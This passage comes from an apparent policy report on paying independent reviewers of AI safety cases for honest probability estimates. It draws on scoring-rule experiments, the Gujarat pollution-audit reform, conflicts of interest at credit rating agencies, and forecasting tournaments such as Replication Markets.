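Reporting a number from a screen is also an odd task, and participants may have suspected a trick. Danz and colleagues therefore repeated an earlier study of gender and competition, in which people form their own beliefs. The 142 students analysed competed at sums in groups of four, then estimated their chance of having come first. Among students who were not shown the payment figures, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's, after adjusting for performance. Among those who were shown the figures,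 the gap was four points, too small to distinguish from chance. The same effect among safety reviewers would hide disagreement, because alarmed and relaxed reviewers would both report more moderate numbers than they believed.

### How well the result holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in their *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the statistics unlikely, but it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test 140 conference attendees on the odds in the British National Lottery, but got only eight participants.

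The best counter-evidence comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Participants at Ohio State University answered some questions alone and others in pairs. Partners discussed the answer in a chat window and had to enter the same number. The experimenters could then read the chats for signs that people believed one thing and reported another. The prize was again $8.

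When the true chance was 60%, 96.6% of individuals on the binarized rule reported it correctly, and so did every pair. For a fair coin, 84.8% of individuals and 93.1% of pairs did. Of the 61 pairs on this rule, 16 experimented with the figures for their chance of winning, and eight at least once reported a different belief from the one they had stated in the chat. The other 43 did neither. One pair, judging whether students at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia, began at 90% and ended at 100% because that seemed to give the highest chance of winning.

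Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh result is partly due to the screen layout, including a slider that makes it easy to enter an inexact number. The slider can't fully explain the result, because the Pittsburgh participants who saw no payment figures used one too. The true answers to the two easy probability questions were 50% and 60%, so there was little or no room for reports to be pulled towards the centre. The Ohio results therefore show that misreporting is often much rarer than 40%, but they are weak evidence about reports of a 3% risk.

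Healy and Kagel also tried eliciting beliefs with a price list. Each participant faces 100 choices between "the prize if the event happens" and "the prize with a stated chance", where the chance rises from 1% to 100%. The point at which they switch to the stated chance is their report, and the experimenter draws one choice at random to count. A reviewer who believes 0.10 but switches at 0.05 picks the worse gamble on five of the 100 choices. A price list is easier to understand than a squared error, and it doesn't require people to combine a belief with a pair of lotteries. But the incentive to report honestly is only half as large. With a $100,000 prize, reporting 0.05 would cost that reviewer $125 instead of $250.

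In the Ohio experiment, the price list and the binarized rule did about equally well. Three of 61 pairs on the price list departed from a stated belief, compared with eight on the binarized rule. Healy recommends using the price list and explaining how it works in the instructions, but not on the screen where people answer.

### Is payment better than simply asking?

Paying for accuracy may not be worth the complication when people have no reason to lie. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared unpaid reports with the binarized rule and with a relative of the price list, in which a random number determines whether the participant gets a bet on the event or a lottery. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort and made their reports less accurate, and the binarized rule reduced accuracy more. Participants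 who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under the random-number method but not under the binarized rule.

Earlier studies disagree. Danz and colleagues cite several experiments in which payment improved reports, and Healy and Kagel warn that unpaid reports tend to be noisier, with more people reporting 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how much of the payment figures participants saw, since this mattered so much in Pittsburgh.

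The comparison with flat-fee reports slightly understates how much paying for honesty could help in safety reviews. An online worker who gets a flat fee for describing an urn has nothing to gain by lying, but a safety reviewer on a flat fee may still hope for another contract, so the flat fee leaves the existing bias in place.

### When a false report pays

Healy and Kagel also tested a rule that rewards exaggeration. A participant's chance of winning the prize equals the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. Under the same formula, a safety reviewer who believes 0.10 gains $8,000 on average by reporting zero. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, an honest report gives a 52% chance of winning and a report of 100% gives a 60% chance, so exaggerating adds 64 cents to the average winnings from an $8 prize.

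Hardly any participants misreported their beliefs to earn more. Of those who answered alone, 89.8% gave the honest report of 60%, as did all 30 pairs. The experimenters hadn't told them that honesty was best, and the screen showed what each report would earn. On another question, one participant persuaded a partner to enter 100 by pointing out that their chance of winning would rise from 52% to 60%. Across all the questions, four of the 30 pairs knowingly reported something other than a belief they had stated.

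People seem to dislike lying enough to give up 64 cents to avoid it, so it is hard to attribute the honesty that experimenters observe to scoring rules. If most people tell the truth even when the payment formula penalizes it, their honesty under a proper scoring rule doesn't show that the rule works.

Larger and more visible stakes change reports, as Armantier and Treich found when they offered bonuses in Burkina Faso. Their larger bonus was twice the maximum scoring payment. A reviewer with a maximum scoring payment of $100,000 and $5 million of future business dependent on the decision would have 50 times as much at stake in the decision as in the score. The reviewer would also have a more direct reason to lie than the participants did, because a false report can win the approval, while the participants' reports could not change a roll of the dice.

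Armantier and Treich also studied the effects of larger scoring payments and of letting participants hedge by taking a separate action. They concluded that both changes, like the bonus, distort reports in complex ways. Healy and Kagel, in their tally of past results, count the same experiment as one in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Some payment may therefore help, but a payer can't assume that paying ten times as much will bring reports closer to the truth.

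### Which results carry over to professional reviewers

Professional reviewers would probably make fewer arithmetic errors than laboratory participants, because they can calculate the expected payment for any report and ask a colleague to check it. With the Pittsburgh calculator, false reports no longer tended to lean towards the centre. The calculator was most useful to participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning, as most people who could review a safety case presumably would.

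The same skill would make reviewers better at finding profitable lies. Only one of the 60 students who saw no payment figures asked for the details afterwards, but a reviewer with $100,000 at stake would read the contract, so a payer can't rely on the formula staying obscure. The contract could state the formula and explain why honesty is best, and the form where reviewers enter the probability could leave out the payment for each possible answer.

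Private interests should matter more for reviewers than they did in the laboratory. Many students will give up 64 cents to be honest, but a firm that would lose its largest client by being honest still has to pay its staff. Professional reviewers also have reputations to protect and may face legal penalties for false reports, which give them more reason to be honest. But their judgements leave more room for self-deception, because a reviewer who reports 0.05 instead of 0.10 can tell themselves that the evidence was ambiguous, while a student who reports a 60% chance as 100% knows that the report is false.

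The effect of larger sums on the pull towards the centre is harder to predict. Reporting 0.05 instead of 0.10 costs a reviewer $250, which is over 1,000 times the roughly 22 cents that a false report of average size cost a student, but less than a tenth as much as a share of the prize. A binarized contract would also leave an honest reviewer who believed 0.10 with a 9% chance of earning nothing for months of work, and people who don't mind losing $8 may be less willing to accept that.

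Delayed results should slow learning by trial and error. The Pittsburgh participants who saw their results after each round were misreporting as often as the fully informed group within four rounds. A reviewer who gets one result a year won't learn from experience whether honest or shaded reports earn more.

These experiments provide little evidence about effort, because the experimenter usually gives participants the belief that a reviewer would spend weeks forming. Where participants had to work out a probability from evidence, payment was not enough to make their answers accurate. Healy and Kagel asked pairs to update a probability after seeing two draws from an urn. Under each payment scheme, more than 90% of pairs got it wrong, as did all the pairs who saw no payment figures. A payer who wants accurate probabilities therefore needs reviewers who can already reason well about them.

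The chats also show that a pair can agree on a wrong answer even when one of them knows the right one. One participant knew that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads but agreed to enter 55% with a partner who favoured 60%. Another pair entered 75% for the same question without exchanging a message. Pairs were paid for accuracy and most got the answer right, so talking usually helped. If the payment had rewarded agreement, as some peer schemes do, both of these pairs would have been rewarded for their wrong answers.

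Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision, for instance whether a belief is above or below the threshold that matters, so that the payer can make a wrong answer more expensive. This is consistent with the argument for a V-shaped payment, which raises the cost of lying from $250 to $5,000 for a reviewer whose belief is 0.10. But at a threshold of 0.05, the honest answer gives that reviewer a 10% chance of $95,000 and the lie gives a 90% chance of $5,000, so a cautious reviewer may well prefer to lie. Paying in chances of a prize should remove that preference in theory, but the Pittsburgh students gave up some of their overall chance of winning to make the two outcomes more equal, which is a reason to test the method on reviewers first.

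## Field evidence from auditors and rating agencies

Participants in the laboratory had a few dollars at stake and no client to please, whereas auditors and credit rating agencies are paid by those they judge. Researchers have sometimes been able to check the auditors' and agencies' reports against the truth. The most detailed evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose these auditors, who paid them and what they were paid for.

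### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

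Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, costs about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements at some of these plants without warning, in visits called backchecks. On average, the auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations lower than the backchecks, and auditors reported a pollutant as within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often. For particles in chimney gases, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the backchecks. 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the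 backchecks. A safety reviewer who wants a system approved has the same reason to report results that just meet the threshold.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random, 233 in the end, for a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. In 2009 the new system had three parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
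- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

This resembles the combination of spot checks and a flat fee that Gao and colleagues analysed, except that in 2009 nobody had told the auditors what would happen if they failed a check. In 2010 the researchers added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the backchecks, then averaged the results into a single score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

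This formula isn't a proper scoring rule. An auditor's pay depends on how accurate the other auditors are. Because the formula adds up signed differences, overstating one pollutant can also offset understating another. But bad reports reduce pay much more under this formula than under the Brier payment. The worst auditors earned a third less than the best, whereas the reviewer who reports 0.05 instead of 0.10 loses less than 0.3% of the expected fee.

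By the last audit season of 2010, the new system had cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The gap between audits and backchecks had shrunk by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 70%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained. For chimney particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

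Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. The size of the estimated reduction depends partly on extreme readings at a few plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

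The same researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. According to their funder report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but, in a preliminary analysis, no significant fall in pollution. The audit reform seems to be better value. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

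### What pay for accuracy added

All these results compare the old system with the full package, including the accuracy pay. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the evidence on accuracy pay comes from when it started.

In 2009, before they were offered money for accuracy, auditors in the new system already reported more pollution than the others. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a fitted trend that the difference fell from 0.22 standard deviations at the start of the year to close to zero by the end. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.44). With curved trends instead of straight ones, the estimated jump was slightly larger, at 0.28.

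The researchers' explanation is that plants were gradually cutting their pollution during 2009, and that the new pay then made auditors report the remaining pollution more accurately. This may well be right, but auditors might instead have been careful at first and become more lenient as they noticed that failed backchecks had no consequences. In that case, accuracy pay was needed to stop the reform from wearing off. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart by comparing audits with backchecks in both groups, because nobody backchecked the comparison plants until late in 2010.

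Other things also changed at the turn of the year. To show each auditor how accuracy would be measured, the researchers applied the pay formula to the 2009 readings, and an auditor who saw a bad score might have improved without being paid to. The number of audit firms working in the new system also rose from 18 to 27. So the experiment is strong evidence for the package but only suggestive evidence for accuracy pay. It can't show what accuracy pay would do on its own, because nobody tried it with plants still choosing their auditors.

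Duflo and colleagues think that the other parts depend on one another too. A higher fee without backchecks would let auditors keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If auditors were backchecked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to be known as lenient, since plants could choose them for it. Tentative evidence suggests that backchecks matter in their own right. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, apparently because they realised that backchecks could happen there too.

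The three recommendations at the front of the report to the funder are random assignment, backchecks and a fixed payment structure, with no mention of a bonus for accuracy.

### Two teams in one rating agency

A credit rating is more like a safety review than a pollution reading is, because it is a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet. The agency grades a bond, from AAA downwards, by how likely the borrower is to default. A default may come years later, but everyone can see it when it does. The borrower usually pays for the rating.

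The best-known failures involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of debts that a bank divides into slices, and the owners of the top slice are paid first. By mid-2009, 80% of the CDOs that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade, according to an International Monetary Fund finding cited in an earlier draft by Duflo and colleagues (2012). *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) attributes the failures to the agencies' weak incentives, since they shared the market among themselves, were almost immune from lawsuits and took their fees from issuers.

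*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares judgements of the same CDOs by two teams at one of the three leading agencies, one of which had a stronger conflict of interest. The ratings team dealt with the banks and issued the initial rating. The surveillance team then monitored the CDO with the same model but did not have to win the business. The comparison covers 355 CDOs for which the surveillance team reported within 180 days of the rating.

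The surveillance team was more pessimistic, rating the underlying debts at least one notch worse for 37% of the CDOs and at least one notch better for only 10%. It also tended to assume that the debts were more likely to default together, which is what endangers the top slice. By its figures, about 20% of the AAA slices failed the agency's own test for that grade, but the agency doesn't seem to have acted on this.

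Later downgrades supported the surveillance team's estimate of joint default. The more that estimate exceeded the ratings team's, the further the AAA slices' ratings tended to fall. An average gap went with only about 9% higher odds of a worse downgrade, but some CDOs had much larger gaps. The teams' disagreement about the quality of the debts didn't predict downgrades once the other differences were taken into account.

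Besides having different incentives from the ratings team, the surveillance team worked later, when the pool of debts was more complete and the market might have changed. Griffin and Tang found that the gaps persisted for pools that were already full and for CDOs rated before 2007, which makes these timing explanations less likely. The surveillance team was not obviously more talented either, since ratings analysts were commonly thought to have better pay and more staff. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), a larger study of 916 CDOs, found that a top agency often enlarged the AAA slice beyond what its main model implied. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

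A rating agency that wanted to pay its analysts for accuracy could have used the surveillance figures within six months, without waiting for defaults. The figures would have measured accuracy imperfectly, but better than the opinion of the people who had sold the rating.

### Does it matter who pays?

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Duflo and colleagues report that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is what one would expect if the hope of business inflates ratings. But we can't tell from a difference between two ratings which one is wrong, and investors may have biases too.

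Borrowers' choices make such comparisons even harder. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade costs the rating agency's client money. Firms may accept these terms because they privately know their prospects are good. An agency that rarely downgrades these firms could therefore be protecting its clients or rating them accurately.

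The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers. It argues that this model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even among mortgage products in the financial crisis, better-rated debt defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the ratings as a ranking of risk, but a decision-maker with a fixed threshold also needs each grade to indicate the right level of risk. Ratings have a poor record on this, because the same grade has carried very different risks for different kinds of debt. According to a summary from the journal Review of Finance, no government bonds rated A defaulted between 1980 and 2010, but 4% of A-rated bonds from financial companies did, as did 27% of A-rated structured products, which include CDOs.

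These numbers are also evidence that who pays is not the only cause of bad ratings. Issuers pay for ratings of ordinary company bonds too, and those ratings held up much better. Structured products were newer and more complicated, so honest mistakes were easier to make and inflated ratings were harder to spot. AI systems are also new and complicated, so reviews of their safety cases face the same two problems.

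Having investors pay for ratings also has drawbacks. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* analyses a model in which the rating agency's effort is hidden. In that model, ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, but investors order ratings too often. Either arrangement can be better for society overall. Competition between agencies lowers both fees and effort.

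Evidence on whether a second rater helps is mixed. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one, and that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor had more lenient assumptions. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that slices with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers shopped for the most lenient agency. The two studies measure different things, but neither gives much reason to think that paying a second rater would keep the first one honest. If agencies imitate their most lenient competitor, paying them for agreement would strengthen that tendency.

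### Proposals to pay raters by results

In 2010 the legal scholars Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed paying rating agencies in the debt they rate. An agency that overrated a bond would then hold a bad investment. *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry* (Rhee, 2014) calls this creative but infeasible, partly because the agency might rate bonds too low.

A rating agency paid in the bonds it rates could gain by rating them too harshly. Suppose its fee is $100,000 in bonds, valued at the issue price, and each bond is actually worth $95. If an honest rating leads to a price of $95, the agency receives bonds worth $100,000. If an inflated rating raises the price to $100, it receives 1,000 bonds worth $95,000. If a harsh rating lowers the price to $90, it receives about 1,111 bonds worth about $105,600.

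Rhee's other objections are practical, and several come from Coffee. The incentive disappears if the agency can sell the bonds at once, but an agency that has to hold them may run out of cash. Moody's had $1.65 billion of operating expenses in 2012 and paid most of them in cash. The agency could also hedge, for example by buying insurance against default, unless the rules forbade it. Paying a safety reviewer in the developer's bonds would raise all of these problems. It would also tie the reviewer's pay to whether the developer defaults, which is what a credit rating predicts, but a developer might cause great harm to the public and still repay its debts.

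Rhee would leave the issuers' fees in place and add a contest. The three largest agencies would each put about 5% of their revenue into a pool, and every few years a regulator would award it to the agency with the most accurate ratings. On 2012 figures, Moody's and Standard & Poor's would each contribute about $98 million a year and Fitch about $34 million. If one of the two larger agencies won, it would collect the whole $230 million. If Fitch won, it would get three times its contribution, and the more accurate of the other two would get the rest.

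The prize is large, but it rewards an agency's whole record, so one lenient rating among many thousands would hardly change the result. Refusing to be lenient, however, could immediately lose the agency a client. The prize also has the weakness that MacKay found in forecasting tournaments, where a competitor who is slightly behind does best by gambling. And the regulator would need a measure of accuracy that agencies couldn't satisfy by adapting their methods to it.

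Penalties are an alternative to prizes. *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* (2009) compares two proposals for penalizing agencies based on how their ratings perform. One such penalty would make an agency hand back its profits from a new type of product if its ratings of that product turn out to be poor. The argument for this penalty applies well to AI. An agency has no reputation to lose on a product that nobody has rated before, so reputation can't keep the early ratings honest. But Rhee warns that larger penalties could cripple a firm that the market depends on, since a single court judgment over a misrated bond could run to a billion dollars or more.

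None of these schemes seems to have been properly tested in practice. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The closest thing to a field test is therefore the bonus in their own experiment, which rewarded auditors for measuring current conditions accurately rather than for forecasting.

The US Congress came closer to adopting the other half of the Gujarat reform. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have had a government body choose the rating agency for each structured product. Congress instead ordered a study of the idea and gave the financial regulator the power to introduce such a system. Rhee objects that whoever assigns the work also decides each agency's market share, and quotes Coffee's objection that agencies with guaranteed work have little reason to compete on quality. Gujarat dealt with this second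 problem by checking the auditors' work, but measurements of waste water are easier to check than forecasts.

### Why AI reviewers are harder to check

The engineers in Gujarat could return after ten days and measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, because the plant kept running whatever the auditor had written. But a blocked AI system has no deployment outcomes to measure, and an approved one may run for years before an incident reveals the danger.

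Auditors in Gujarat only had to report the pollution they measured, but a reviewer of a safety case also has to judge its argument. The payer could have another team rerun some of the tests in the case. This would expose a reviewer who had invented results, but not one who had missed a flaw in the argument.

Defaults take longer to appear than pollution, but they are common enough to use for comparing agencies. If bonds with the same grade default 4% of the time when rated by one agency and 8% when rated by another, about 280 bonds from each would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, as they might be for serious AI incidents, the same comparison would need about 12,000 deployments per reviewer. Both figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. Defaults on the mortgage products of 2005–2007 were not, so an agency could have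 looked accurate for years before the products failed together.

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on an outcome, so they reduce what the reviewer gains from pleasing the developer even if the system is blocked or the harm is very rare. Since a false report costs the reviewer so little under the Brier payment, removing the hope of repeat business may do more than any affordable increase in K. The evidence from Gujarat doesn't prove that this would work without backchecks, because the auditors there who were randomly assigned and centrally paid always faced backchecks too.

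Assigning reviewers to AI developers would also be harder to organise than assigning auditors was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and an audit took about three days of visits. Few people can review a frontier safety case, and the six who reviewed DeepMind's spent three months on it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning a client's business takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would save effort in AI too, but they would also give the reviewer and the developer more time to become friends.

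## Forecasting projects that scored experts after the fact

No regulator seems to have paid rating agencies according to how their forecasts turned out, but several research projects have paid or ranked forecasters that way. Most of these forecasters had no client to please, so their results are good evidence of how much informed people can foresee, but much weaker evidence of how payment affects people with a reason to lie.

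### Three thousand claims and few tests

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme called SCORE to find quick ways of judging whether social science findings are reliable. The slow way is replication, in which a second team repeats a study with new data. One of SCORE's forecasting teams, Replication Markets, asked volunteers how likely each of 3,000 published claims was to replicate, meaning that the second team would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. In a comment on *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a team member estimated that a replication cost about $10,000 and a forecast about $660, most of it salaries.

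*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that 478 people had signed up when the first survey opened and that 226 completed it, about 80% of whom were academics. The organisers expected other teams to test only about 5% of the claims and didn't know which ones. A payer has a similar problem when reviewers assess many systems that never run. The problem was less serious in this project because the forecasts didn't influence which claims the testers chose.

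### How to pay forecasters when most results never come

*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon 2021) describes the two payment rules that Replication Markets used. In each of ten rounds, forecasters first spent a week answering surveys on about 300 claims, divided into batches of ten. The organisers scored the answers with Liu and Chen's surrogate rule, which treats other people's reports as an imperfect indicator of the true outcome. The four best scorers in each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20. The organisers planned to pay these prizes at the end of each round, long before any replication.

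There was some evidence that this would reward the right people. When Liu and Chen tested their method on seven sets of human judgements, scores calculated without the true answers ranked reports in much the same order as scores calculated with them. Honest reports maximise a forecaster's average score, but the prizes went to the top four, so someone facing many careful rivals might do better by exaggerating, as MacKay warned about tournaments. The only forecaster to recognise that a famous finding was false would also probably score badly on it, because the reference answer came from the crowd.

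The second rule applied to a prediction market that opened after each survey. If the testers chose a claim, a "yes" share earned one point if the claim replicated, and a "no" share earned one point if it failed. If nobody tested the claim, both shares were worthless. Traders got 300 points a round and lost any they didn't spend.

Without that last condition, hardly anyone would have traded. Suppose a "yes" share costs 0.40 points, a trader believes the claim has a 0.60 chance of replicating, and testers choose one claim in 30. If the purchase doesn't move the price, 100 points spent on "yes" shares buy 250 of them and return 5 points on average, while 100 points spent on "no" shares return 2.2. A trader who could keep unspent points would buy neither, but one who has to spend them does best by buying the shares that match their real opinion.

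Traders still had reason to focus on claims they thought the testers would choose, since doubling the chance of a test doubles the expected return. Likewise, a reviewer whose pay depended only on deployed systems would have little reason to study one that looked certain to be blocked.

The planned market prizes were $900 per tested claim, to be shared out when the results arrived. With the survey prizes, they came to about $46 for each claim that was forecast, or 7% of the $660.

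After five rounds, the organisers widened the definition of a test so that later shares would also pay out on replications using existing data. The pandemic delayed the replications. The organisers had meant to finish forecasting by mid-2020, and SCORE published its main results in April 2026. A contract for safety reviewers would need to specify who bears the cost of such changes.

### What the replications showed

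Before judging individual claims, the volunteers had estimated what share would replicate. Their average estimate was 49%, and the market's was 47%. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the tests, announced in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that 49% of 164 papers had replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of claims did. The forecast was very accurate, but it may not have required much insight, because earlier projects had also found that about half of results replicated.

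Predicting which claims would replicate was harder. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications, just over 1% of the 3,000 claims. Replication Markets classified 73% of those 37 correctly. Another team, repliCATS, whose participants discussed the claims in groups, classified 68% correctly. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each team had a 76% chance of ranking the pair correctly.

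With 37 results, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points. Zimmer (2026), writing about SCORE in The New York Times, reports 132 replications and a similar accuracy of about three-quarters.

Some of the markets' accuracy came from their opening prices. The organisers set each claim's opening price from its p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the original result. Claims with the strongest statistical evidence started at 0.80 and the others at 0.40 or 0.30, so the prices would have been informative forecasts even if nobody had traded.

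Forecasters did less well on claims from Covid-19 preprints, which SCORE added after the pandemic began. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), people with experience of judging research classified 61% of 29 claims correctly, while beginners classified 69% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been 66% accurate.

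*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate project. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the replication results, and survey answers had a correlation of 0.26. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

The share of correct classifications would be an even worse measure for safety reviewers. If 1% of systems cause an incident, a reviewer who approves every system is right 99% of the time.

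### Letting the forecasts choose the tests

One experiment came closer to the safety reviewer's position because its forecasts determined which results anyone would see. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 published experiments. They had promised to replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random from the other 17. To keep traders interested in the middle group, they multiplied payoffs on each study by the inverse of its chance of selection, a factor of 8.5 for those 17 studies. Chen and colleagues proposed this correction for decisions made partly at random.

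The traders' forecasts worked reasonably well. Ten of the 12 studies they trusted most replicated, compared with four of the 12 they trusted least. Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive evidence because the p-value was 0.036, and they had required one below 0.005 for statistical significance.

A regulator couldn't copy the design. Almost half of the tests went to the studies that traders thought most likely to fail, which in safety review would mean deploying the systems with the worst reports. The experimenters could run tests they expected to fail because a failed replication only costs money and perhaps damages somebody's reputation.

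### The persuasion tournament

Nothing like a $10,000 replication can settle questions about catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, collected probabilities for many such questions in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts as participants. Over four months, they forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

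The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that may never resolve, they used reciprocal scoring, because a participant who correctly predicted human extinction could not have collected a reward.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

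| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the Brier payment with K = $100,000, a forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result would have earned about $4,500, one of 8.6% about $16,500, and one of 50% $75,000.

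Despite the gap on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good argument for hiring several reviewers.

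Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A payer who scored safety reviewers on similar questions would often have to pay a reviewer who just predicted that nothing would happen as much as one who had studied for months.

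### Do people with stakes forecast worse?

The tournament's experts forecast AI more accurately than its superforecasters did, even though people who work on a technology may gain from optimism about it, which could bias their forecasts. When progress is fast, that bias leads to the same forecast as an insider's knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about technologies that fell short of expectations. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts overestimated it by more. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters on these questions, as they had with AI, but this time it made them less accurate.

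The same tendency was milder in Replication Markets. Gordon and colleagues report that participants expected 48.7% of claims in their own fields to replicate, compared with 45.6% in other fields. In separate comparisons for each field, only economists were clearly more optimistic about their own field than outsiders were. People who had taken part in a replication study gave lower estimates overall, though the evidence for this was weaker.

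None of these comparisons separates the effect of a financial interest from the effects of knowledge, enthusiasm or professional habits. They also concern progress and research quality rather than harm. A company leader who correctly predicts how capable a model will be may still have good reason to understate the harm it could do, and a good record of predicting capabilities does not guard against that.

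### From short-range accuracy to severe harm

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. A payer therefore can't use these short-range records to decide whether to believe the people who think catastrophe is likely or those who think it is not.

Accurate short-range forecasters may still be better than others at judging catastrophes. Nobody can test this until the long-range questions have answers. The 38 questions may also have been a poor way to identify skill, given how little the groups differed.

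More questions resolve in 2030, but few of them concern severe harm, and some will be settled by odd tests. One depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and experts gave it 9%.

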